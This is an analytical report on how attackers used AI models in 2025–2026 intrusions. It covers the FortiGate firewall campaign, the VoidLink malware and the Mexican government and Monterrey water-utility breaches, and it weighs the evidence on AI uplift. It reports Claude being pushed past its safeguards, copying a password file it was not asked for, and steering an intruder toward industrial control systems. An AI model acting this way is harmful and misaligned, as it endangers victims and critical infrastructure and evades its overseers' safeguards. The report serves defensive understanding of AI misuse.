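# How attackers use AI models to organise scripts, tools and exploits, and where that help stops

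## How an intrusion is put together, and what AI could change

A computer intrusion means entering someone else's computers or network without permission, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. Most intrusions consist of a long series of small tasks, and until recently people did all of them with the help of ordinary programs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now write code, run programs and read the output, and attackers use them for some of this work.

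How much AI models help attackers is disputed. Until early 2026, most public reports found that AI made attackers faster but did not give them new abilities. Later reports describe AI writing working attack code for previously unknown software flaws. Claims about what AI cannot yet do therefore mean little without a date and the name of a model.

### From the first scan to the stolen data

The usual vocabulary for the stages comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its "tactics" are an attacker's goals at a given moment, and its "techniques" are ways of reaching them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the catalogue now holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Older studies count 14 tactics, because in April MITRE split defence evasion into hiding from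 the defender and breaking the defender's security tools. Five stages are enough to follow a case. The example used here is a made-up furniture wholesaler with three hundred employees, an online shop and a remote-access system for staff who work from home.

Criminals and spies both have to find a target, and neither needs a technical discovery to do it. Criminals scan the internet for a particular product, or search public files for passwords that somebody left in them. The wholesaler is one of thousands of results, and the criminals may never have heard of it. Running the scanner, removing duplicates and guessing which entries belong to firms with money is tedious work. A spy starts with a particular organisation in mind, such as a ministry or a drone maker, and has to judge who holds the wanted information.

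The attacker then has to get in, which they can do by logging in with a stolen password, persuading an employee to give them access, or using a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. A known vulnerability has already been made public, usually with a fix that some owners have not installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for one. Invention can matter a great deal at this stage. Someone looking for a zero-day must find an error that the product's own engineers missed, then turn it into an exploit that works reliably. Running a published exploit is closer to following instructions, but it can fail when the target machine differs from the one its author used, and somebody then has to find out why.

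Once inside, the attacker usually controls one machine, with the rights of one ordinary user, in a network whose layout they don't know. MITRE calls the next task discovery. The attacker mostly queries computers for lists of accounts, shared folders and other computers, then reads the results, which can run to thousands of lines. An experienced intruder skims them and stops at the one entry that matters, such as a backup server. Recognising that entry is a skill that comes from having seen many networks.

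Lateral movement means going from the first computer entered to others in the same network. At the wholesaler, it may take only a password that an administrator used on every server. It is harder on a hardened target, one that is patched, well configured and monitored. The obvious routes are closed, a wrong attempt may raise an alarm, and the attacker has to combine small weaknesses in an order that nobody has written down. Many networks are much less well defended. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found in its 2025 investigations that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

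The last stage is taking the data. Copying files is easy, but it takes work to decide which files, out of several hundred gigabytes, will sell or embarrass the owner enough to make him pay.

These steps are often split between groups, with one breaking in and passing the access to another. The median time between entry and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek. Mandiant's researchers attribute the drop to closer cooperation between the groups and, in many cases, to an automated process that delivers the second group's malicious software directly. Ordinary automation can apparently make a handover this fast, so speed alone is poor evidence that attackers used AI.

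Every stage also needs tooling, meaning the scripts and programs an attacker uses around an exploit, such as scanners, control panels, and parsers that turn raw output into usable lists. Much of it consists of commodity tools, which are publicly available security programs that both testers and attackers use. Somebody has to write short scripts so that one program can read another's output, and rewrite them when they break. Language models do this kind of work well, which matters most to attackers who cannot program, because a task that merely irritates a good programmer may end their attempt.

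### Old flaws and stolen passwords

An attacker who can only follow instructions still has many potential victims. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Leaving aside errors and misuse by insiders, attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches, by phishing (deceptive messages) in 16 per cent and by abusing passwords and other credentials in 13 per cent. The last figure understates the importance of passwords. It would have been 16 per cent if Verizon had not just begun to count live impersonation, typically by telephone, as a separate way in. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39 per cent of breaches.

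Attackers can also use old vulnerabilities. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited in practice. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws that scanners found in their systems in 2025, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Verizon also found that attackers tried to exploit nearly half of the listed flaws almost every day. Of these, 80 per cent dated from before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to patch them.

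The dates make it doubtful that AI caused the rise in exploited vulnerabilities, which had stood at 20 per cent a year earlier. Verizon's incidents end in October 2025, and the company places the growing impact of AI on vulnerability research in 2026. Exploits have also been the most common way in for six years running in Mandiant's investigations, a streak that began before ChatGPT existed. Slow patching explains a good deal of the rise. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to deal with in 2025, up from 11.

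Attackers who use AI still break in by the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company found among users of its Claude models. The methods it lists are stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and its investigators saw no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique. That finding concerns kinds of attack, not individual vulnerabilities, and at least two of the groups had zero-day exploits, which target vulnerabilities that nobody had documented before.

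### Agents and orchestration

A person who asks a chatbot for a script still has to run it, read the error message and come back with another question. An AI agent, a model that can run tools and act on the results over many steps, can do this itself. It needs scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. Depending on the scaffolding, the same model can be limited to answering questions or can carry out tasks somewhat like a junior employee.

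Orchestration means dividing an operation into tasks, assigning them to tools or agents, and using each result to choose the next task. The leader of a human team does this, and a script that runs five programs in a fixed order does a rigid version of it. A model could add the ability to choose tasks as results come in. For example, it could read the results from the wholesaler's network, drop a line of work that has led nowhere, and reassign its agents to the backup server.

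In June, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) pointed out in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that version 18 of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had identifiers for each technique but none for an AI system that chains them together and decides when to change course. The three work at Anthropic, whose analysts had been trying to classify their own cases with the catalogue. MITRE's October version adds techniques that use AI, and its new entries include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Even so, readers can learn from a list of techniques what happened in a network, but very little about whether a person or an AI system was in charge.

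In the operations that Anthropic describes, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, the model's role ranged from answering an engineer's questions to working against several victims for days with hardly any supervision. People kept the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to interpret the results and how to make money from them. More autonomy did not reliably mean more harm, and in several of the most serious compromises a human directed every step.

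### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. This is hard to measure because we can observe only one of the two cases. A gang that robs the wholesaler with Claude's help might have robbed it anyway, a week later and with more effort.

Heavy use of AI therefore does not prove uplift. In data Anthropic gave Verizon on banned accounts, phishing made up 44 per cent of the methods of getting in that users had asked Claude to help with. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches has barely moved in years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing messages any more successful against organisations. That is plausible, but the flat share does not prove it, because the total number of breaches could still have grown.

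Anthropic assesses uplift in three dimensions: speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from entry to theft, and the September report describes breaches that took two to three hours. Scale is how many victims the same people can handle, and in the same report individual operators handled dozens at once. Depth is harder to count, and is best understood as how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems and how much use they can make of what they find. This depends on making sense of unfamiliar networks, and Anthropic's investigators describe operators who often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model.

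An attacker can gain in one dimension and not in the others. An expert who could have done everything by hand may gain only speed. A beginner who would have given up at the wholesaler's login page but now steals its customer database has gained depth, even if every technique is ten years old. A "new capability" can therefore be new to the world or only new to the person. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that AI was automating and scaling techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, and not yet opening up novel or rare ones. That rules out only capabilities new to the world, because Verizon also wrote that AI was putting known techniques within reach of less skilled attackers. It added that its assessment might be obsolete by the time the report came out.

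### Where the evidence comes from

The richest source is the logs of a company that supplies a model. They contain the attacker's requests, the model's answers and, where an agent ran tools, much of what the tools returned, all timestamped, so they show more directly than any other source which tasks the model did. But a supplier sees only the use of its own models, and attackers can switch to a competitor's model or run one themselves. Attackers also use stolen access keys, and their activity then appears under the name of the key's owner. The logs may not show what happened on the victim's systems, or may contain only the attacker's account of it. For example, Anthropic reports that one group "claimed" it could control the current of car chargers in people's homes, but reports nothing further about it.

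Another difficulty is how the cases were selected. Anthropic calls its September cases the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues had a broader sample, but they too kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risky behaviour they found. Logs like these are useful for learning what some attackers have done with a model, but unreliable for estimating how many attackers do it.

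Investigators sometimes obtain files from an attacker's own server because the attacker forgot to secure it. These may include scripts, target lists, notes and conversations with several models. The files are valuable because they can show failed attempts, which criminals don't advertise and victims may never notice. But attackers careless enough to leave a server open may also be worse than average at the rest of the job. Any claim in the files that a break-in succeeded needs confirmation from the victim, especially if a model wrote it.

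Traces in malicious code are the weakest of the four. A program's comments and style may suggest that a model wrote it, but honest programmers also use models, and attackers copy code from one another. Even proof that AI wrote the program would not show whether the attacker could have managed without it. Verizon doubted whether an organisation under attack could notice the use of AI at all.

Controlled tests are the only kind of evidence that can show how the same task goes without AI. Researchers give a task to people with and without AI and calculate the uplift from the difference, or they run an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. They know exactly what the target was and can repeat the attempt. But the tests are less realistic than actual intrusions, because volunteers are not criminals and nobody may be monitoring the simulated network.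 The results also apply only to the models tested, which may be out of date within months.

Nearly everyone who publishes on this subject also sells related products or services. Anthropic sells Claude, and a report on foiled attacks advertises the company's vigilance and, less directly, the power of its models. Anthropic writes that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and mentions their safeguards in the same sentence. The finding may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the logs. Mandiant sells the kind of investigations it reports on. Verizon, a telecommunications company, advises firms with outdated cellular modems to consider 5G network slicing, which it offers. These interests probably affect which cases the companies choose to report more than the accuracy of each account.

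Two reports that agree may also share a source. Verizon's findings on attackers' use of AI are based on 793 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and February 2026. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts from the same company, over almost the same months.

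## The FortiGate campaign of early 2026, run by a low-skilled attacker

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. FortiGates, made by the security company Fortinet, filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and often also serve as the gateway through which employees log in from home. The main account of the campaign is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS. AWS analysts believe that one person or a small group ran the campaign for money, with no known link to a government.

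AWS did not see the attacker exploit any vulnerability in the FortiGates. Owners had left the management page, where an administrator changes the settings, open to the internet with a weak or reused password and no second check such as a code from a phone. The attacker scanned for these pages and tried common passwords. The victims had little else in common, so the attacker probably took whatever the scan turned up. Some groups of devices seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company that runs networks for others, so the number of victims could be well below or well above 600.

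The attacker copied configuration files from the firewalls. These files contain recoverable passwords and describe the network behind the device, which was enough for the attacker to log in and start exploring. In several organisations the attacker then took over Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions, and copied the complete database of credentials. The attacker also went after backup servers. AWS reads this as preparation for ransomware, since victims who cannot restore their files are more likely to pay, but it reports no case in which the attacker deployed it. It may have been too early to tell, because Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) appeared on 20 February, two days after the last activity that AWS counted.

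### Plans, scripts and dashboards

The attacker left working files, including attack plans, victims' configurations and source code, on a publicly accessible server. AWS concluded from these files that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, but did not name them. CyberInsider also drew on a separate researcher's study of an exposed server, apparently from the same campaign, and identified the models as Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

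The attacker relied mainly on one AI service to write tools, draw up plans and help with daily operations. They used a second when they got stuck inside a particular network. Once, they gave it the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the machines that their own tools could not.

The plans listed the steps of an attack in order of priority, with a time estimate and an expected success rate. Some cited academic research on AI agents that attack computers. AWS takes this as a hint that the attacker follows the research, but the model may equally well have added the references on its own.

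Much of the code handled what the attacker had stolen. Scripts sorted the configuration files and extracted passwords from them, others automated the logins, and dashboards collected the results. After login, a reconnaissance tool listed the networks behind a firewall, sorted them by size, picked out the important servers and ran widely available scanners to produce a list of targets. At a firm like the furniture wholesaler, the attacker would have received a short list of machines worth trying without reading the raw output.

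According to CyberInsider, one program worked through many victims in parallel, and another passed the findings to the models, which returned a plan for each network. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in some cases the attacker had also given an AI coding agent permission to run attack programs in a victim's network without a person approving each command.

The logs of one deployment list 2,516 targets in 106 countries, far more than the 600 firewalls in 55 countries that AWS reported. The figures measure different things, because the attacker did not necessarily get into every target that the program processed. But CyberInsider reports that each run began with a FortiGate configuration file, so the attacker may have had many more of these files than AWS knew about. CyberInsider also mentions scripts that probably used an old, known Fortinet vulnerability to decrypt stored passwords.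 If so, the statement that the attacker exploited no FortiGate vulnerability is true only of the initial access.

### Where the attacker got stuck

Once inside a network, the attacker tried exploits for several known vulnerabilities, but AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward automated attacks. According to the attacker's own notes, exploits failed because the owner had installed the fix, the service was unreachable, or the vulnerability did not affect the version the victim was running.

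According to AWS, the models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. They could not compile a custom exploit (turn its source code into a program that runs), work out why an exploit had failed, or think of another approach when the standard one did not work. The final assessment of one victim described the key systems as "well-protected", with "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". The attacker then moved on to easier targets, as they usually did.

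Accurate commands are of little use if the attacker can't tell the model what went wrong, because a model can plan only from the facts it receives. When a server differs from the plan, an experienced intruder knows which details to report back. An inexperienced one will probably paste in an error message that leaves out the important part, and get another plausible plan that fails for the same reason.

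The attacker's habit of moving on from hard targets is weaker evidence of low skill than it looks, because a very good attacker with hundreds of easy targets would also skip the hard ones. The recorded failures are stronger evidence, since the attacker had no obvious reason to invent them. They still need some care, because AWS says that the attacker also used AI to write operational reports. The description "well-protected" may therefore have come from a model, and a better intruder might have found a way into the same network.

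### Was the advantage scale or skill?

AWS concludes that the attacker's advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The attacker's failures support the claim about skill reasonably well. The claim about scale is harder to establish because it depends on how much the attacker could have done without AI.

AWS says that the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, made a similar claim in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. These are estimates by people who know the field, but neither source offers a comparison to support them. The figure of 600 does little to support them either, because it counts break-ins. Scanning for login pages and guessing passwords is the part of the operation that least needs a language model, since ordinary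 programs did both long before ChatGPT.

Six hundred firewalls is a modest total for this type of attack. SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) describes a larger campaign against the same kind of firewall, in which attackers had been guessing passwords since at least February and by June were intercepting traffic on more than 19,000 devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they targeted over 430,000 FortiGates. The comparison is imperfect because these attackers had more than 250 servers and may also have used AI.

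The attacker may also have used some ready-made tools. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a server AWS had linked to the campaign was running CyberStrikeAI, a free platform that connects more than 100 security tools to an AI-based orchestration system and has its own dashboard. A developer in China had published it in November 2025. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, saw the server communicate with FortiGates, but traffic records don't show which program was responsible. AWS does not mention the platform and attributes the attacker's toolkit to AI-assisted development. If the attacker relied on CyberStrikeAI, the campaign's scale was partly due to its developer's work.

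Nick Harris, a security officer whom Williams interviewed, goes further and calls the campaign "standard automation via custom tooling". That seems right about the break-ins but too dismissive of what came next. AI probably made the most difference in sorting many configuration files and reading the layouts of hundreds of unfamiliar networks, tedious work that used to need several people. AWS gives no exact figures for this stage, saying only that the attacker took over Active Directory in "multiple" organisations.

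Williams reports that in December 2025 the attacker was using a public tool for connecting models to security programs, and within eight weeks had replaced it with a system of their own. Few beginners do that, which makes the attacker's skill harder to judge. Perhaps they knew more about building software than about breaking into networks, or perhaps the models built the system while the attacker mostly watched. AWS's rating of "low-to-medium" skill could fit either explanation. So could the poor code, because if a model wrote it, its quality mainly shows what the attacker was willing to accept.

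The attacker may also have gained some depth, relative to where they started. They could not repair a failed exploit, yet they copied the complete credential databases of several organisations. Whether they could have done this without AI depends on how weak the victims' defences were, and in at least one case the password for the most powerful account in the network was readable in plain text.

All of this comes from one careless attacker's open server. A more careful attacker with the same models might have got further.

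### Signs that a model wrote the code

AWS had the source code of the reconnaissance tool and judged that AI had helped write it. The comments only repeated function names, and the documentation stubs were empty. Its author had put more effort into formatting than into what the program did. The tool also read its data in a crude way that works only if the data looks as expected. It worked for the attacker's purpose but failed in unusual cases, which AWS considers typical of AI-generated code that nobody has revised much.

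*Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes another example, an intrusion on 3 June 2026. The intruder logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script that listed the users, computers and groups in Active Directory. About half an hour later, they brought in a legitimate file-transfer program that attackers often use to steal data. Huntress stresses that the script was the only new part of an old sequence.

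The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the intruder had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the script ran. It printed its progress in several colours and produced a polished report on the theft, which the intruder probably did not need. It had five methods of finding the server that controls the network, where a human programmer would have chosen one or two. The fifth method still contained an example server name that the intruder had failed to replace. This mistake probably did no harm, because the script used the fifth method only if the other four had failed.

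Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", and with so many signs in one file it is hard to disagree. Each sign is weaker by itself, since people left example names in copied code long before chatbots and many programmers use colours. The signs also conflict. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* cites misplaced comments and odd structure as evidence of AI in one malicious script, but consistent comments and clean structure as evidence of AI in a malicious browser extension. If both untidy and tidy code count as evidence, an investigator who expects to find AI will usually find it. For the untidy script, Huntress also relied on an AI tool's opinion that a machine had written it.

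### VoidLink and the skilled user

Investigators found no such hints in the code of VoidLink. This malware controls Linux machines, especially in cloud systems, and has more than 30 add-on modules for use after a break-in. The security company Check Point at first thought a coordinated team had made it. The company changed its mind only because the developer, like the FortiGate attacker, had left files on an open server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes from these files that a single person probably made the malware with TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant.

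The developer started in late November 2025 with a small amount of existing code and what seem to have been design notes. Before having the model write any malware, they had it produce a detailed design, coding style rules, and a work plan for three fictional teams. An agent then wrote the program in stages, each of which had to end with code that passed its tests. A file dated 4 December, about a week after the start, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Check Point Research gave the same documents to a model, repeated the procedure, and got code that resembled the original, which makes its account of the method believable.

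Its comparison with human labour is less convincing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) states that the project would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. This figure comes from the developer's planning documents, where a model estimated the work of imaginary teams, and the earliest of those documents allowed for 20 weeks. A week is remarkably fast, but nobody measured how long real programmers would need, so a claim of "thirty times faster" would be unsupported.

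VoidLink also shows that AI-written malware can pass for professional work, so we should trust the signs of AI authorship less. Check Point (2026) now says that AI leaves no traces in the code itself, but one case cannot prove that, and the script from June is a counterexample. The signs identify careless users, so anyone who counts AI-written malware by its silly comments will find mostly amateurs and may wrongly conclude that AI helps mostly amateurs.

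Check Point Research says the developer contributed deep security knowledge and a disciplined method. It contrasts this with the users of criminal forums, most of whom ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine. The evidence for the developer's knowledge is partly circular, since it rests on the quality of a program that a model wrote. But somebody had to choose the starting design, test the results, join the parts and correct the specifications, and Check Point Research says that its procedure leaves these jobs to the developer. They require a person who can tell good work from bad, which the FortiGate attacker apparently could not do when an exploit failed.

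Check Point concludes that method matters more than the choice of model, but its own observations in the forums suggest that the model also matters a good deal, and that in early 2026 a disciplined method still needed a good commercial one. Criminals who ran models on their own computers to escape bans and safeguards complained of high costs and invented answers. One seller of attack tools called the practice "more of a burden than something productive".

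VoidLink and the FortiGate campaign were such different jobs that the difference between them can't all be put down to skill. A developer can run a program a hundred times in private and get some idea of what to fix from each failed test. An intruder learns much less from a failed attempt on a stranger's server and may set off an alarm. VoidLink's developer might have got stuck in the same patched networks as the FortiGate attacker. Check Point Research describes how VoidLink was made, which tells us little about how its developer would do in an intrusion.

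In a 2025 case, an unskilled attacker made several attempts at a script that would steal financial data and send it to them over the messaging service Telegram. The first version, which Huntress found on several machines, was supposed to look for credentials for the accounting program QuickBooks, but had no function for sending anything. A day later the attacker tried again, this time targeting the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They had changed only the web addresses, so the script still searched for QuickBooks data while reporting on Coinbase, and collected nothing. The third version, which looked for customers of the bank Chase, worked.

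The three scripts suggest that AI can sometimes compensate for gaps in an attacker's skill, provided the task is simple and the attacker can fail and try again, although Huntress says of another failed attack that it cannot. A skilled programmer would have spotted both mistakes before using the script. This attacker needed three attempts on real victims, and each attempt gave defenders another chance to notice. Skill would have saved time and reduced exposure, but the attacker eventually got a working script without it. Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of user is, and the 832 banned accounts are better evidence for that.

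The FortiGate attacker was weakest at deciding what to ask the model after a command failed, a step that an agent handles itself. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* listed "rapid modifications of failed requests" among the common characteristics of attacks by AI agents ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). An agent's quick second attempt is not always better than the first, but it doesn't depend on the user understanding what went wrong.

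## The Mexican government breaches and the water utility that held

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used AI models from two American companies to break into nine Mexican government bodies, according to the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security. The attacker's main tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. Because it was an agent, it could deal with some of the kinds of command failures that had left the FortiGate attacker stuck.

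Gambit learned of the breaches from files that the attacker had left exposed on the internet, much as AWS learned of the FortiGate campaign. The files included long conversations with Claude. Gambit published a first account on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

The attacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, Gambit told Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). Gambit's most quoted figure is 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Gambit also lists 15.5 million vehicle registrations and several million property records. SOCRadar reports that the stolen data also included health information and details about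 victims of domestic violence.

The number of victims differs between accounts. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reported ten agencies and a financial institution. Gambit's April report lists nine agencies. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, counts eleven government organisations and a water utility in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Part of the difference may be that some sources count break-ins, which gives a higher number than counting only thefts. SOCRadar's table of Gambit's findings lists only a compromised Active Directory for the state government of Tamaulipas and only an exploited mail server for Mexico City's health department, with no mention of stolen data.

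### Five commands per prompt

The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) both took these figures from Gambit, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

Each session averaged about 32 prompts and 156 commands, or roughly five commands per prompt. Somebody was therefore at the keyboard for most of the campaign, reading results and giving new instructions. The model may have worked alone for long stretches, which an average would not show, but Check Point Research's description of this and similar cases as "autonomous" seems too strong when people intervened more than a thousand times.

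Claude sometimes went beyond its instructions. According to Check Point Research, after it gained full control of a civil registry server, it copied the file of stored passwords, which the attacker had not asked for in that session. The step was not surprising, because Claude was working from general guidance on intrusions that the attacker had supplied.

Gambit also found that Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of the remote commands on the victims' computers. That figure does not measure Claude Code's share of the work, because an agent may send ten small queries where a practised intruder sends one, and the decision to attack the tax authority required no command.

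Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the attacker wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them. Simpson concludes that some of the break-ins may have been opportunistic. If so, Claude helped choose the victims, a decision people made themselves in most of the operations Anthropic has described.

The attacker exploited at least 20 specific vulnerabilities, by Gambit's count, and used more than 400 custom scripts. The FortiGate attacker, by contrast, had largely failed with exploits. An agent that can read an error and try again may explain the difference. This attacker may also have been more skilled, or the Mexican systems easier to enter.

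There is some evidence that they were easy. The security company CloudSEK lists eleven attacks and leaks from 2024, before Claude Code existed, that a group called Mexican Mafia carried out or claimed, nearly all against Mexican public bodies. The group's leader said that breaking into Mexico City's judiciary took "10 to 15 minutes" because its old systems lacked updates. That may be a boast, but the group did publish the judiciary's source code and the credentials of more than 160,000 users.

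The same list allows a rough comparison of speed. At least four named members of Mexican Mafia produced eleven incidents over most of a year, some of them small, while the attacker in Gambit's report got into nine agencies in about two months. Nobody knows how many hours the group or the attacker worked, and several of the older claims are disputed. Still, the comparison fits the view that AI gave this attacker speed and scale, while making it hard to argue that Mexican agencies would have been safe without AI.

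### Claude for the break-ins, GPT for the reading

The attacker gave the two suppliers' models different jobs. During the live intrusion, Claude Code looked for ways in, wrote exploits, mapped networks and obtained higher privileges. The attacker sent data from the victims' servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into structured reports in Spanish. According to Live Science, GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. The attacker then used the reports to give Claude new tasks.

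This is full orchestration. The FortiGate attacker also used two models, but turned to the second mainly when stuck. In Mexico, the second model had a fixed, tedious task. A person spending ten minutes on each of the 305 servers would need more than fifty hours, and would probably start skimming well before the end.

Bloomberg's first reports described a different division of work, in which the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. The attacker asked it about lateral movement, which credentials would open which systems, and the risk of detection. Both accounts may be correct, since the attacker could have used ChatGPT for advice and GPT-4.1, called from scripts, for bulk reading. Simpson described "thousands of detailed reports" with plans that named the next internal targets, which matches the GPT-4.1 output described in the later account.

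OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with this. The company told Bloomberg that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Yet Gambit reports that an OpenAI model processed stolen data from hundreds of servers. OpenAI may have meant that its tools refused only the requests that were openly about hacking. Requests to summarise a server's settings look much like ordinary administration, and a model could answer thousands of them without refusing. OpenAI also made the statement in February, before Gambit published its technical report.

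### Denials and confirmations

Several of the alleged victims deny that anyone broke in. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco also denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected, which is hard to reconcile with the denial from the tax authority, a federal body.

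A clean access log is weak evidence against a breach when the intruder may have used real credentials, because the intrusion would look like an employee logging in. Mexico's anti-corruption ministry seems to have considered this possibility. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the ministry opened inquiries to find out whether the data left through outside access or the misuse of insiders' credentials. Officials had already said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), it was unclear whether these were the same breaches.

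Mexican authorities have wrongly denied a breach before. When the state government of Oaxaca denied one in 2024, the hackers put their group's image on the government's official website, where it stayed for hours, according to CloudSEK.

Gambit stood to gain from publicity about a chatbot user breaching 195 million records, although that does not make its findings false. On the day Bloomberg reported them, the company launched publicly and announced 61 million dollars in funding. Some of the evidence also came from the models' own reports. The most reliable check would be to compare the stolen records with the originals, which only the agencies hold.

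Anthropic confirmed part of Gambit's account. A representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative also said that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, but that Claude still refused some requests after the campaign had begun. Gambit also found refusals throughout, including demands for proof that the work was authorised. This evidence establishes that somebody misused Claude against Mexican targets, but not which agencies lost which data. Anthropic can see its model's conversations, so it may know more than it has said.

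Nobody has identified the attacker. Gambit does not believe a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it knew. Accounts differ on how many people were involved. Hackread and Check Point Research follow Gambit's technical report in describing a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Conversations with a model are poor evidence of the number, because three people sharing an account and a set of notes could leave much the same record as one.

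The number of attackers matters for any estimate of uplift. Check Point Research argues that one operator can now reach the "operational footprint of an advanced team", and it sees the same architecture here as in GTG-1002, a state-run espionage campaign that also used Claude Code. If three or four people carried out the Mexican breaches, the operation was still fast for a group that size, but much less remarkable.

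CloudSEK studied a later, similar campaign in the region and attributes it with medium confidence to the group Mexican Mafia. It says the breaches in Gambit's report were not attributed to that group, though it sees overlaps.

### Inside the Monterrey water utility

One victim was the municipal water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to analyse this intrusion because a water utility has two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) handles email, invoices and contracts. Its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker who breaks into the IT can steal documents, but one who gains control of the OT might be able to interrupt the water supply.

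The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026. Dragos reports in *AI in the Breach* that it examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. Dragos analysed the files itself, but Gambit had found them, so Dragos is better able to confirm what the attacker's tools did than how complete the collection is.

The largest item was a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, which the attacker used after getting into a network. Claude named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules handled tasks such as mapping the network, collecting credentials, querying Active Directory and opening databases, all using publicly available techniques. Live Science describes a program of 17,550 lines that passed stolen data to GPT-4.1. The similar length suggests that this was the same program or a closely related one.

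Claude kept adding functions to the program and fixing it as the attacker reported failures. It did the same with a separate command-and-control program, which attackers use to control machines they have broken into. According to Dragos, the second program went from a basic version to "production-grade" within two days.

The two-day figure is a measurement, or close to one, because files and conversations carry dates, while "production-grade" is a judgement that Dragos does not define. Dragos also estimates that AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. This is believable for 49 modules based on public techniques, since models are trained on many examples of each. But an attacker without AI could have downloaded commodity tools that do many of the same things instead of writing the modules, so the fair comparison is with the time it takes to learn and combine those tools.

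Custom tools do have an advantage when something breaks. At Monterrey, Claude wrote the tool, received the result and revised the tool, so the attacker needed to understand much less about the tool or the result.

### The gateway

The attacker had asked Claude to gather information across the utility's internal network, without mentioning industrial equipment. Claude found a server running a gateway between the office network and the industrial systems, with a web page for monitoring and control. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude recognised the gateway's purpose, classified it as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network.

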